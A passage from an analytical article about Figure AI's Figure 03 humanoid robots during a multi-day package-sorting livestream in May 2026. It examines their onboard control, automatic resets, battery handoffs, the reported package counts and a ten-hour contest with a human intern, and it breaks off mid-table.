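All three networks ran on computers inside the robots, with no remote human involvement, according to Adcock. Running them on a remote server would have risked delays. If a signal took 50 milliseconds to reach the server and return, the robot would be ten System 1 targets behind. A varying delay is worse than a constant one, because the policy cannot learn how far ahead to aim. System 0 could not run remotely, since it has only one millisecond for each command.

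Onboard computing also means that a computer fault stops only one robot, and another can take its place. If the robots shared a server, an outage would stop all of them at once, which Figure would count as a failure.

The sources are less clear about which computer the robots carried. Markman Capital Insight names two Nvidia RTX modules and says that Figure has confirmed this. But Martin described a second RTX module being added to Figure 02 in 2024, so the newsletter may have attributed the older robot's hardware to the newer one. NVIDIA (2025) listed Figure among the early adopters of Jetson Thor, a robot computer with 7.5 times the AI computing power of its predecessor. Figure could have been testing it without installing it in every robot, and the company's page on Figure 03 does not name a processor.

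The robots signalled for a replacement when their batteries ran low, The Star reported. Adcock did not explain whether the signal went directly to another robot or through a central program that managed the shift.

Helix-02 can sometimes coordinate two robots without messages. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots make a bed together with no central coordinator and no exchange of data. Each robot watches the other through its own cameras and responds to its movements. This works because both robots can see the bed and each other. A robot waiting on a charger may not be able to see the conveyor, and cameras don't show how much charge another robot has left, so coordinating charging probably requires some kind of message.

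Requesting a replacement robot is far less demanding than controlling the joints remotely. If the request arrives a few seconds late, the working robot can carry on, provided it sent the request early enough. The run still depended on communication, but only occasionally and with plenty of time to spare.

Figure 03 also has a wireless link for uploading recordings at up to 10 gigabits per second. A robot with onboard computing can still send and receive a lot of data, and in principle a person could send it commands over a wireless connection. Onboard computing therefore does not establish whether the robots worked without human help.

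### What Figure has published about the sorting policy

Figure appears to have published no training data and no controlled test for the policy that sorted packages in May 2026, but its general reports on Helix-02 give some relevant information. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, from March 2026, describes a robot that learned to wipe surfaces, carry bins and throw a pillow onto a couch with new data and no new algorithms. In the bedroom report, Figure says "the same underlying approach" had also learned logistics tasks.

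Figure therefore probably trained the standard Helix-02 design on demonstrations of package sorting. But the wording is loose enough that an "approach" could cover several separately trained networks, and the logistics tasks could include the 2025 work.

| Claim about the May 2026 policy | Basis |
|---|---|
| It belonged to Helix-02 and ran on the robots | Adcock's statements about the run |
| It worked from camera images | Adcock's statements about the run |
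| Its three layers ran at the speeds described above | Figure's general report on Helix-02 |
| It used the palm cameras and fingertip sensors | Inference from the same report |
| It kept the visual memory and position record of 2025 | Inference from the 2025 reports |
| It learned from a particular number of hours of sorting | No published number |

Journalists have sometimes filled the last gap with numbers that don't apply to Helix-02. The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* repeats a TechTimes statement that the system controlled 35 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. That was the number for the upper body alone in Figure AI's February 2025 system, so the number for Helix-02 should be higher.

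The eight hours of demonstrations cited in some accounts of Helix-02 come from Figure's first sorting report, also from February 2025. By June 2025, the company was using 60 hours. Adcock told Bloomberg in May 2026 that training data remained one of Figure's two largest bottlenecks, so the 2026 policy probably learned from at least that much.

The Machine Herald also says "the policy" learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion data. That data trained System 0, which receives no images, so it cannot have taught a robot to find a barcode. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a programme for training Helix on video of people, and robots trained on such video alone learned to navigate cluttered rooms. Figure has not said whether the sorting policy benefited from this programme.

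The robots' progress is hard to explain without a controlled test. Figure's 2025 comparisons showed roughly how much some changes contributed. Between June 2025 and May 2026, however, the average time per package fell from about four seconds to about three while the robot, the sensors, the network and probably the training data all changed. The packages may have changed too, since Figure did not disclose the mix. A useful test would give both robots the same packages, then repeat the trial with the palm cameras or fingertip sensors switched off. Figure has less reason to run one now that it has moved on to Helix 2.5, which Adcock (2026) announced in September.

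The 2026 policy also has no measured accuracy to compare with its three-second pace. The Star reported only a goal of 90% success in flipping packages for barcode scanning. That looks like a step backwards from June 2025, when Figure AI reported 94.4% of barcodes correctly placed, at a slower pace. Perhaps Figure accepted more errors in exchange for speed.

The two percentages may also measure different things, since the 2025 number covered all packages and the goal may cover only those the robot has to turn over. If half the packages needed turning and the robot placed all the others correctly, a 90% success rate for turns would mean 95% overall. Unless Figure publishes a definition and a count, nobody outside the company can tell whether the faster robot was also more accurate.

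## The eight-hour shift of 13 May 2026 and recovery from errors

Figure's longest public package-sorting run was still the hour it showed in June 2025 when Scott Walter challenged the company to do much better. Walter, an industrial simulation specialist who co-founded Deneb Robotics in 1985, argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could match human speed through an eight-hour shift without intervention. RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026) reports that Adcock replied, "We already do this every day at Figure." Pressed to prove it, he wrote, "Texting the film crew, livestream tomorrow." Adcock later confirmed that the run began as a response to Walter, according to an Interesting Engineering article quoted by Human Progress.

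Adcock also warned about the stream, "High odds something breaks." This fits a little awkwardly with the claim that the robots already did such shifts every day. Perhaps robots broke down during some of those shifts, but Figure does not seem to have released any records of them.

Walter, as reported, did not specify whether a single robot had to work the whole shift. RoboHorizon gives the robots' stated battery life as about five hours, so one Figure 03 could not have done it without recharging. Figure had three robots take turns at one person's job, and Adcock had promised "a team of humanoid robots" in his launch post. Using several robots seems a reasonable reading of the challenge, since a warehouse mainly needs the station staffed at all times.

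### The station

*I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages* (Pain, 2026) describes the working robot standing between a chute on its left and a conveyor belt on its right. The robot turned to pick up a package from the chute, then turned back and pushed it onto the belt with the label down. Two more robots stood on chargers in the background. Viewers soon named the three Bob, Frank and Gary.

An on-screen counter showed the number of packages. Alan Timm, a hobbyist whose notes appear in Messerschmidt's mailing-list thread *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)* (2026), thought that, if anything, the counter missed some packages. Figure has not explained what made the counter advance, so the total may include packages that the robot laid the wrong way round or knocked to the floor.

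The same packages probably passed the robot many times. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor, told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. He presented the run as a test of reliability, not a realistic measure of how much a busy warehouse could process. Timm had guessed from the video that the belt fed the packages back to the start. The investor's account is fairly credible because it makes the demonstration less impressive, so someone promoting the company would have had little reason to invent it.

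Nobody has reported how many packages were on the loop. If there were 300 and the robot sorted one every three seconds, each would come back every 15 minutes, or 32 times in eight hours. The counter would show 9,600 packages, although only 300 of them would be different.

The loop makes the job easier because the same package sizes, materials and labels repeat. If the policy can handle all of them in the first hour, the robot will not encounter an unfamiliar package in the seventh. The robot still has to work out a new grasp each time, because the packages land in a different heap. The eight hours therefore tested the robots on many arrangements of packages but perhaps on few kinds of package. Mistakes also matter less than they would in a warehouse. A package with its barcode facing the wrong way comes round again, while one that falls off the belt stays out of the loop until somebody puts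 it back.

Reports disagree about where the run took place. The Machine Herald, citing Humanoids Daily, gives Figure's headquarters in Sunnyvale, California. Humanoid Guide and Goargula AI News (2026) both say Business Insider placed it at the company's San Jose headquarters. San Jose is almost certainly right, because Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), from September, refers to "the Figure campus in San Jose". A photo caption in O'Brien's *Robot startups see huge market in replacing human workers* (2023) shows that Figure had a test facility in Sunnyvale in October 2023, so the other reports probably relied on an old address.

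The two cities are next to each other. More importantly, the run took place on Figure's own premises, where the company could choose the packages, the lighting and the rate at which packages arrived. It would not fully control any of these at a customer's warehouse.

### The work cycle and the missing count

The robot had to detect the barcode, pick up the package and place it on the belt with the barcode down. Pain described it leaning forward for packages slightly out of reach and swaying its head as it followed them. Each time it turned towards the chute, it raised its left arm to clear a metal wall. Some viewers mistook this gesture for an operator adjusting a headset.

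Pain's favourite movement was how the robot turned a cardboard box. It tipped the box on its fingers and swung it so that it landed on the correct side. This is quicker than putting the box down and gripping it again, but the robot has less control while the box swings.

Boxes also seem to have given the robots more trouble than bags. Timm noticed that the robots placed soft packages almost perfectly but left many boxes with the label facing sideways. This is probably because a bag has only two faces, so one flip always corrects it, while a box has six, so the robot has to choose which way to turn it and how far.

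Figure does not appear to have published a package count for the eight-hour mark. Its announcement gave no detailed throughput numbers or error rates, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts*. Ticong reported the nearest count, more than 22,000 packages after more than 17 hours. At that pace, about 2.8 seconds per package, the robots would have handled about 10,350 in eight hours. The count of 28,000 at 24 hours implies a slightly slower pace and about 9,300 in eight hours. The true number was probably near 10,000.

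A team working at exactly three seconds per package, the speed Adcock attributes to people, would handle 9,600 packages in eight hours. If Adcock's standard is right, the robots therefore seem to have roughly met the first part of Walter's challenge. The estimates also include any time the robots spent stuck or changing places, so they must have moved somewhat faster than the average while working.

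### Correcting a movement

The robots made mistakes throughout the shift but kept going because they had three ways to recover. The quickest is to correct a movement before it ends, which Figure AI's 2025 policy could already do. Helix-02 should be able to do the same using its palm cameras and fingertip sensors.

A policy of this kind can recover from a missed grasp without a separate routine. If the hand misses the package, the next images show the package still lying there, and the network outputs another reach. To a viewer, the correction may look like a slight fumble and a delay of about a second.

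But trying again does not always help. Pain, who published his account on 20 May, near the end of the run, often saw the robot reach for a package as if it were an inch closer than it was. Sometimes it missed five or six times in a row. If one grasp in ten failed and each attempt were independent, five misses in a row would happen with only one package in 100,000 (0.1^5), or about once in ten shifts, but Pain said the robot did this regularly. The attempts therefore cannot have been independent. After a miss, neither the package nor the robot's feet have moved, so the cameras capture nearly the same scene and the network outputs nearly the same faulty reach.

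Pain blamed the robot's depth perception, but a small calibration error that made the robot misjudge the position of its own hand would look much the same to a viewer. In either case, the robot's next attempt can go better only if something changes first.

The robot could also get stuck without touching anything. When the packages lay in an unusual arrangement, Pain saw it waver between them until one happened to move or a reset began. Imitation learning makes this likely, because operators facing similar heaps will have chosen different packages, and the policy has learned some tendency to reach for each.

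### The automatic reset

Adcock said on X that Helix starts an automatic reset if the robot gets stuck or the policy "goes out of distribution", according to Glitchwire. He added that viewers would occasionally see this.

According to Pain, after the five or six failed grasps the robot raised its arms to chest height, repositioned its feet, seemed to restart its software, and went back to work. Pain was guessing about the restart, because a robot restarting a program looks the same as one standing still for a moment.

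AI News' *Tesla Robot RIVAL Livestream*, a video about glitches in the eight-hour stream, describes a similar sequence. While pulling out packages, the robot suddenly stood up straight, adjusted its stance, searched for a grip and carried on with a yellow package. The video shows another reset at package 4,150, about three and a half hours into the shift at three seconds per package. These two accounts, from opposite ends of the run, agree well with each other and with Adcock's description.

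Such a simple routine could plausibly work for several reasons. Raising the arms gives the head cameras a clear view of the heap. The operators probably began many of their demonstrations from a similar posture, in which case the reset returns the policy to a situation common in its training data. Moving the feet changes the robot's distance from the packages, which alters both the camera images and the arms' reach. This could be especially useful if the robot had drifted slightly from its usual spot over thousands of turns. If the policy still has a memory of recent images and positions, clearing it would remove the record of the failed attempts. Figure has not explained which of these the reset relies on.

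It has not explained what triggers a reset either. Of Adcock's two conditions, a stuck robot is much easier to detect, because a timer is enough. If a robot reset after 15 seconds without placing a package, and each attempt took three seconds, it would reset after five misses, which would match Pain's description.

Detecting that a policy is out of distribution is harder because a neural network outputs some movement for any image, however strange. Engineers can compare the network's internal response to a scene with its responses during training, or train several networks and check whether their outputs differ. Figure may use a method like these. A timer would also catch many of these cases, since a robot in this state usually stops placing packages.

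A timer would not detect a robot that keeps working but makes mistakes. If the policy misread one type of label and laid those packages on the wrong side, the count would keep rising and no reset would follow. So even a perfect record of recovering from getting stuck would be weak evidence that the robots sorted accurately.

It is also not known how often the resets happened. Adcock's "occasionally" could mean once an hour or once every ten minutes, and the rate can't be worked out from the package count. For example, if a robot got stuck every 15 minutes and lost 30 seconds each time, it would reset 32 times in a shift and lose 16 minutes. It could still handle 9,600 packages by taking 2.9 seconds per package instead of three, a difference no viewer would notice.

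The frequency of resets matters to a customer because any reset might fail. If 99% of resets succeeded, a robot that needed 32 of them during the shift would have about a 28% chance of at least one failed reset (1 − 0.99^32), compared with about 4% for a robot that needed only four.

It is also unclear what happened to the packages during the resets. In one reset in the AI News video, packages stopped arriving, and the narrator wondered whether the robot could control the conveyor. The robot may have signalled the belt to stop, a person may have stopped the supply, or the chute may have been full, in which case nothing could move until the robot took a package out.

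The difference matters in a real warehouse, where upstream machinery might keep delivering packages during a reset. At 1,200 packages an hour, a 30-second reset would add ten to the pile, leaving the robot with a harder sorting task than the one it had just failed. If the supply paused for each reset, the robots in the stream never faced this buildup.

Pain also thought, though he was not sure, that a person off camera nudged packages down the chute with what looked like a broom handle when the robot got stuck. If he was right, some of the robot's recoveries involved human intervention. He was watching a week after the eight-hour shift.

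### Leaving for maintenance

A reset cannot cool an overheated motor or repair a torn fingertip. Adcock said a robot with a hardware or software problem can walk away for maintenance by itself while another takes its place. This is much like the swap for a low battery, which viewers saw several times on the first day. A robot can read its battery level directly, and probably also detect an overheated motor or the loss of a camera, but it would have much more difficulty detecting a worn fingertip that makes it drop slightly more packages than before.

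Accounts of the first eight hours describe resets and battery changes but do not seem to include a robot leaving because of a fault, so the evidence for this part of the system comes mostly from Adcock's description.

Self-removal also requires that the faulty robot can still walk. A robot that fell over or lost the use of a knee would stay at the station and might block its replacement, and a person would probably have to drag it away.

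The protection that the spare robots offered depends on how many robots the job needed. Timm judged from the swaps that continuous work required all three, because two had to charge or cool down while the third worked. If so, losing any one would eventually leave a gap in the work. Suppose each robot has a 5% chance of breaking down during a shift, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least one is then about 14% (1 − 0.95^3). If any one robot could instead keep the work going alone, the team would fail only if all three broke down, a chance of one in 8,000.

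Figure could reduce this risk by bringing in a fourth robot. According to Glitchwire, it had delivered more than 350 Figure 03s by then. The Machine Herald notes that later coverage mentions a robot called Jim, which suggests that the group of robots changed during the week. It is unknown how many spare robots Figure had on the first day.

Spare robots also help more when hardware breaks than when the policy fails. All of them run the same network, so if one robot cannot sort a heap of packages, the next may well fail too. The replacement has slightly different camera angles and a new starting position, but a reset already provides some of that.

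Under Figure's definition, a robot leaving for maintenance does not count as a failure as long as another takes over. The shift would have failed only if the robots had no way to continue.

### The decision to continue

According to Figure, that did not happen in the first eight hours. "After zero failures yesterday, we decided to keep going," Adcock wrote the next day. Ticong described the 24-hour run as a continuation of the same shift, and the count of 22,000 packages at 17 hours fits that account because it leaves no room for a long break. TechRadar reported the run as a plan to try the same challenge again, which could suggest a fresh start.

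Figure had a good statistical reason to carry on, whatever its actual motive. A clean shift, like the one-hour video, could partly be luck. A team of robots that failed once every three hours on average would still get through about one eight-hour shift in 14, but only about one 24-hour run in 3,000 (e^(−24/3)). Adcock wrote of having a failure, "Statistically we probably will at some point."

The longer run also helped address the doubt about whether the stream was live. On the first afternoon, Timm remarked that if he were Figure, he would have recorded it in advance to avoid surprises. A day later he wrote that he might have to take this back. The robots were still working, and they now wore name tags with nicknames that viewers had given them during the stream. Figure could hardly have filmed those tags before the stream began, but they are evidence only about the second day, not the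 first eight hours.

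## Past 24 hours: batteries, charging and handoffs

The run passed 24 hours on the morning of 14 May, but no robot worked for that long. Humanoid Guide reported that one robot stood at the conveyor while two others waited on chargers, and that the three took turns. Each therefore worked about eight hours on average during the first day, in separate stints. Figure has not published each robot's hours, so the split may have been uneven.

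Glitchwire (2026) quotes Adcock's announcement of "over 24 hours of continuous autonomous operation". The claim is accurate for the position at the conveyor, which is mostly what a warehouse manager would care about. But it is weaker evidence about the machine than a full day's work by one robot would be, because the robots took turns and each Figure 03 spent about sixteen hours away from the belt, charging and cooling down.

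### The battery and the charger

Figure 03's battery stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for five hours "at peak performance" according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, or an average draw of 460 watts. Very little of this goes into lifting packages, since raising a half-kilogram parcel 30 centimetres every three seconds takes about half a watt. The robot uses the rest to move and hold up its own body, keep its balance and run its computers, and nearly all of it ends up as heat.

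Adcock gave Bloomberg a shorter running time of four hours, according to The Star, and heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* also gives about four. The four-hour and five-hour figures could both be right. At 460 watts, four hours of work use 80% of the battery, which leaves a reserve for the walk to the charger and any delay in getting a replacement. Alternatively, sorting may take more power than Figure assumed. A robot that emptied its battery in four hours would draw 575 watts.

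Figure built the battery into the torso, where its case also carries part of the robot's load. This saves weight but presumably rules out swapping batteries in a minute or two. A robot with a low battery therefore has to stop working to recharge.

The robot charges through its feet. It steps onto a stand containing a coil that carries an alternating current, and the coil's changing magnetic field produces a current in coils inside the feet. The robot does not have to handle a plug, but it must put its feet in roughly the right place. Figure gives the charging power as 2 kilowatts.

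At that power, filling an empty battery takes at least 69 minutes. It probably takes longer, because some power is lost between the coils, lithium batteries charge more slowly as they approach full, and the robot needs power for its computers and perhaps to stay upright on the stand. If these effects reduced the average charging power by a fifth, a full charge would take 86 minutes.

RoboHorizon's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Now Work 24/7, Never Calling in Sick* (2026) puts a full recharge at about an hour. That is slightly less than the minimum time needed to charge an empty battery, but it is consistent with a robot returning with some charge left. A robot that has used 80% of its battery needs 1.84 kilowatt-hours, which takes 55 minutes at full charging power.

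Fast charging also heats the battery, so Figure built cooling components into the battery's casing and uses moving air to carry the heat away. The company designed the battery to keep flames inside if one cell fails, and tested this by heating a cell until it failed. This precaution makes sense for robots that charge all night, perhaps with nobody nearby.

### How one robot replaces another

Figure had been practising these exchanges since at least February 2026. The Rundown Robotics' *Figure's 24/7 humanoid staff* reported that month that seven Figure 03 robots were operating around the clock at the company's headquarters and handing off when their batteries ran low. The videos showed them standing, turning and walking. Figure had not disclosed what work they did, so the exercise may have tested the charging routine but not whether one robot could take over another's job.

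No single report describes a whole handoff from the May run, but several together cover most of it. When its battery runs low, the working robot signals for a replacement, though Figure has not published the battery level at which this happens. At 460 watts, every 5% of the battery lasts 15 minutes, so even a fairly late request should leave enough time for the handoff.

A charged robot then leaves its stand and walks to the conveyor. In The Financial News' *Coupang Part-Time Jobs May All Disappear* (2026), the robot called Frank slowly approached and stood behind Gary, which was still sorting. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?*, Gary then stopped and slowly stepped away, Frank moved in and continued the work, and Gary walked to the charging station.

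Two stands are enough for three robots, because the replacement robot frees its stand when it leaves for the conveyor. RoboHorizon describes the same arrangement in February, when a charged robot would leave its dock to make room for one with a low battery. A faulty robot would go to a separate triage area.

Having the replacement wait nearby keeps the interruption short. If the robots need 20 seconds to change places, the team sorts about seven fewer packages. The departing robot walks to the charger only after the other has taken over, so a problem on the way does not immediately stop the sorting. If the robot stood slightly off the coils and failed to charge, sorting might not be affected until that robot's next turn.

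### One hour or four hours between handoffs

Adcock's four-hour cycles imply five handoffs within the first 24 hours. But Alan Timm, the hobbyist who started the mailing-list thread Messerschmidt replied to, wrote on the first afternoon that each robot worked for an hour before a swap. One-hour shifts would mean 23 handoffs over the same period.

The difference affects how well we can judge the handoffs' reliability. Even if every handoff succeeded, five would be too few to rule out a failure rate of 40%, because a team that failed that often would still complete five in a row about 8% of the time (0.6^5). Its chance of completing 23 in a row would be less than one in 100,000.

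Timm suggested two reasons for the hourly swaps. One was that the battery lasted only an hour at this level of activity. This is hard to believe, because the robot would have to draw 2.3 kilowatts, five times the average from Figure's numbers, and get rid of more heat than a typical electric room heater produces.

His other suggestion was that the robots needed to cool down. This is more plausible but still a guess, and neither Figure nor Adcock seems to have confirmed it. A motor under a steady load warms quickly at first and then levels off, because it loses heat faster as it gets hotter. For example, if its temperature rises by 63% of the remaining amount every half hour, it completes 86% of the total rise after one hour and practically all of it after four. A robot might then be able to work for one hour but not four if the safe limit for its motors is in the last 14% of that rise.

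Later evidence suggests that the robots did not need such frequent breaks. ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) describes a ten-hour contest that began on 17 May. One robot replaced another after about an hour, and the next change came more than three hours later. The first robot may already have been working for some time when the contest began, which would explain its short stint. The second robot's stint shows that a Figure 03 could sort for over three hours without a cooling break, at least by the fifth day.

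Two Korean newspapers reported much longer stints. The Financial News reported that Gary worked for about eight hours before Frank took over. The Asia Business Daily put the stint at 7 hours and 44 minutes and about 10,000 packages. To last that long on one charge, Gary would have had to draw less than 300 watts on average, well below Figure's 460 watts.

These numbers almost certainly belong to the whole team. Ten thousand packages in 7 hours and 44 minutes is 2.78 seconds per package, the same as the team's average over the first 17 hours. Glitchwire quotes a viewer crediting Frank with "10k packages" as the count climbed. Most likely, Frank replaced Gary at about the time the count reached 10,000, and people credited whichever robot they were watching with the total on the screen.

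If so, there was a handoff shortly before the eight-hour mark. This doesn't settle which account of the timing is right, since 7 hours and 44 minutes could be two stints of just under four hours or eight of just under one.

Four hours is probably the better estimate for most of the run. It agrees with the battery's capacity, ForkLog's account and what Adcock told Bloomberg. Timm wrote only about four hours into the stream, so he could have seen no more than a few swaps. He may still have been right about the first afternoon, because Figure may have changed the robots more often at first, perhaps to check each one or keep their batteries nearly full.

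### How many robots one position needs

Timm concluded from the swaps that continuous work required three robots. A short calculation suggests that two would have been enough if neither broke down.

If a robot can work for R hours before leaving and spends C hours away, including the walk, charging and any cooling, it is available for R hours out of every R + C. To keep one position staffed, the team needs at least (R + C) / R robots, rounded up to a whole number.

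| Assumption | R (hours) | C (hours) | (R + C) / R | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours of work, full charge | 5 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2 |
| Four hours of work, full charge | 4 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 2 |
| Four hours of work, charging at half power | 4 | 2.3 | 1.58 | 2 |
| One hour of work empties the battery | 1 | 1.15 | 2.15 | 3 |
| One hour of work, two hours of cooling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Two robots are enough if the time each needs away from the position (C) is no longer than the time it works (R). With four-hour stints, the first robot works from hour 0 to hour 4 while the second waits. They then swap, and the first has four hours for about 70 minutes of charging. The position needs a third robot if C is greater than R, and a fourth if C is more than twice R.

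Battery size doesn't much affect how many robots are needed. A robot that draws 460 watts and charges at 2,000 watts needs 0.23 hours of charging for each hour of work, whether it works for one hour or five. If robots leave only to charge, two are enough as long as each uses less power than the charger supplies. A bigger battery mainly makes handoffs less frequent. Hourly swaps do not by themselves show that the team needed three robots, unless each robot also had to cool down for longer than it had worked.

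The third robot was probably a spare. If each robot again has a 5% chance of breaking down during a shift and the work needs two, a team of two has nearly a 10% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95^2). A team of three can keep going after losing one, and has only about a 0.7% chance of losing two or more. The spare also gives staff more time to react. Without it, when one robot fails, the other can work only until its own battery runs low, which could be anywhere from four minutes to four hours later.

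If three robots take equal four-hour turns, each works for four hours in every twelve, charges for a little over one, and stands idle, fully charged, for nearly seven. A large warehouse could reduce this idle time by sharing robots between positions. At 1.29 robots per position, ten positions would need 13 robots plus a few spares, rather than 20 or 30. This assumes that the robots can walk between positions and that their handoffs don't all fall at the same time.

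Other hobbyists questioned whether the job needed a walking robot. In Messerschmidt's forwarded copy of the thread, Marco Walther pointed out that the station looked permanent and proposed fixing two-armed upper bodies on both sides of the belt, with stereo cameras above. They would need no batteries, and he expected almost twice the output. Another member, Karim Virani, replied that the humanoid was meant to fill in when a temporary worker calls in sick at a site without dedicated machinery.

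Walther's argument is strong for the job in the livestream. The electricity would cost only about $2 a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but because the robots run on batteries, a company has to buy at least two to fill one position. A machine powered by a cable would not need a second robot to cover charging, though it might still need a spare for breakdowns. Virani's reply depends on robots moving between jobs, and during this run they walked only between the conveyor and the area around it.

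### Frank, Rose and Jim

The three robots on the morning of 14 May were Bob, Frank and Gary. That afternoon a robot called Rose replaced Frank, Timm wrote the next day. Judging by his messages, the stream had begun at around 10 a.m. Pacific time, so Rose joined about 26 to 32 hours into the run. The original three robots therefore probably did all the sorting in the first 24 hours.

Four robots had taken part by the time the run neared 48 hours, but only three at a time, since Timm listed Gary, Bob and Rose as the robots still working at that point. TechRepublic describes Rose as a fourth robot joining the others, which could suggest that the team grew to four, but Timm's account is more specific.

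Timm found no explanation for why Frank left. Frank may have had a fault, or Figure may have wanted to inspect a robot that had been working for a day. A breakdown after 30 hours, with Frank at the belt for perhaps ten of them, would be one of the few clues to how long a Figure 03 can go without repair. Timm also saw a robot walk past in the background, so Figure evidently had other robots nearby.

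A robot called Jim joined later, probably between 48 and 81 hours. Jim was not on Timm's list at 48 hours but is named in the Seoul Economic Daily's coverage, which The Machine Herald cites for the count at 81 hours. By the end, heise online listed the three robots as Bob, Jim and Rose, which suggests that Jim had replaced Gary.

Only the name Bob appears in both the first and the last list. If each name stayed with one machine, at least five robots shared the work over the whole run, but staff could move the name tags between robots. Figure does not seem to have published serial numbers or a log of hours for each robot, so outsiders cannot calculate how long any of them worked in total.

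### The package count up to 40 hours

Most of the reported package counts fit a single steady pace, even though they seem to disagree. The most precise early count, which The Machine Herald credits to Humanoids Daily, is 33,137 packages at about 26 hours, or 2.82 seconds per package. The last column of the table shows what the count would have been at each point if the robots had kept exactly that pace from the start.

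| Time | Packages reported | Source | Seconds per package | Count at a steady 2.82 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 h 44 min | about 10,000 | The Asia Business Daily | 2.78 | about 9,900 |
| 17 hours | over 22,000 | Ticong | 2.78 | about 21,700 |
| 24 hours | over 28,000 | TechRepublic | 3.09 | about 30,600 |
| 24 hours | over 30,000 | Humanoid Guide | 2.88 | about 30,600 |
| 26 hours | 33,137 | The Machine Herald | 2.82 | 33,137 |
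| 30 hours | over 38,000 | TechRepublic | 2.84 | about 38,200 |
| 38 hours | nearly 50,000 | The Machine Herald | 2.74 | about 48,400 |
| 40 hours | over 50,000 | TechRepublic | 2.88 | about 51,000 |

Only the count of 28,000 at 24 hours is far from the steady pace. Many articles repeated that count, including Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*, which took it from Interesting Engineering. Humanoid Guide's other article took the count of 30,000 from Business Insider, which attributed it to Adcock.

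The package count determines whether the robots were as fast as people. With 28,000 packages in 24 hours, they averaged 3.09 seconds per package, slightly slower than the three seconds Adcock gave for people. With 30,000, they averaged 2.88 seconds, slightly faster.

The higher count is much more likely to be right. If the robots had sorted 28,000 packages by hour 24, they would have needed to place one every 1.4 seconds to reach 33,137 by hour 26, twice as fast as at any other time. They would also have had to slow to about 4.2 seconds per package between hours 17 and 24. No report mentions either change.

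At a steady 2.82 seconds per package, the count would have passed 28,000 after about 22 hours. Somebody probably took that number from the screen or an earlier post, and it then appeared alongside the news that the run had reached 24 hours. Both reports say "more than", so neither is strictly wrong, but the true count at 24 hours was probably between 30,000 and 31,000.

The Asia Business Daily's numbers also suggest about 10,300 packages for the eight-hour shift, not the 9,300 implied by the count of 28,000.

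The average time per package did not rise noticeably during the second day, which is some indirect evidence that the robots were not slowing down to protect their motors from heat. But most of the counts are round numbers and the times are approximate, so a slowdown of two or three percent could easily go unnoticed.

The same is true of the time lost to handoffs. Even 23 handoffs in a day, each leaving the belt unattended for 20 seconds, would lower the team's count by only about 160 packages out of more than 30,000. The steady count fits Adcock's statement that the robots had almost no downtime, but readers can't tell from it how often the robots changed places or how smoothly.

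## The ten-hour contest with a person and the end at 200 hours

For the first four days of the run, the only measure of human speed to compare with the robots was Adcock's estimate of three seconds per package. On 17 May he posted, "We got bored. Time for Man vs. Machine," and a Figure intern sorted packages against the robots on camera for ten hours. Most reports call him Aime, but Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives his full name as Aimé Gérard.

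Gérard, the intern, competed against a team of robots that replaced each other as usual, although Imperatrice (2026), in *« C’est la dernière fois qu’un humain gagnera »*, describes the contest as a duel between him and one Figure 03. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test* says the robots changed about every hour, but ForkLog's account includes a stint of more than three hours. Perhaps somebody assumed that the early first handoff set the pattern for the whole day.

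Gérard did the same job as the robots but received the meal breaks and paid rest breaks that California labour law requires, according to BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI’s Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest*. ForkLog reported that many people betting on the contest expected the robots to win.

Gérard won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, a margin of 192, or 1.5%. Adcock gave the averages as 2.79 seconds per package for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots. At that pace, the robots would have needed about nine more minutes to sort another 192 packages. Eighteen automatic resets of 30 seconds each over the ten hours would have taken the same amount of time.

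### How fast Gérard worked

The two averages make the contest look closer than it was. Dividing ten hours (36,000 seconds) by 12,924 packages gives 2.79 seconds per package, and dividing it by 12,732 gives 2.83, so Adcock must have used the full ten hours for both sides. Gérard's average therefore includes his lunch break, and he worked faster than 2.79 seconds per package when he was at the belt.

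How much faster depends on the length of his breaks, which Figure does not seem to have published. California generally requires a 30-minute meal break and two ten-minute rest breaks in a ten-hour shift. If Gérard took exactly those 50 minutes, he sorted for 33,000 seconds and averaged 2.55 seconds per package. His average would have been 2.65 seconds with 30 minutes of breaks and 2.51 seconds with an hour.

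The robots lost very little time to handoffs, so their working pace was close to their average. On the 50-minute assumption, they took about a quarter of a second, or nearly 11%, longer per package than Gérard did while he was working. Most reports gave the difference as four hundredths of a second.

If a warehouse leaves the position empty while its worker is at lunch, Gérard's average of 2.79 seconds per package is the right measure of his speed. If a colleague steps in, his working pace matters more. The robots always had another robot available to take over. Two people covering each other's breaks at Gérard's working pace would have sorted about 14,100 packages in ten hours, nearly 1,400 more than the robots.

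### How the lead changed

ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026) and BeInCrypto both report that the robots overtook Gérard around hour five, after he took a bathroom break, and that he later regained the lead. Digital Today attributes the robots' lead to his breaks in general, including those the law required.

A lunch break probably explains the lead change better than a bathroom break does. Workers in California normally have to start their meal break before the end of the fifth hour, which is about when the lead changed. The robots would have sorted some 640 packages during a half-hour lunch, but only about 100 during a five-minute bathroom break.

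Only the final scores in the table are real. The rest shows how the contest would have gone if both sides had worked at a constant pace and Gérard had taken his breaks at plausible times.

| Time since the start | Gérard | Robots | Gérard's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 00 min, first rest break begins | 2,820 | 2,546 | 273 |
| 2 h 10 min, first rest break ends | 2,820 | 2,759 | 61 |
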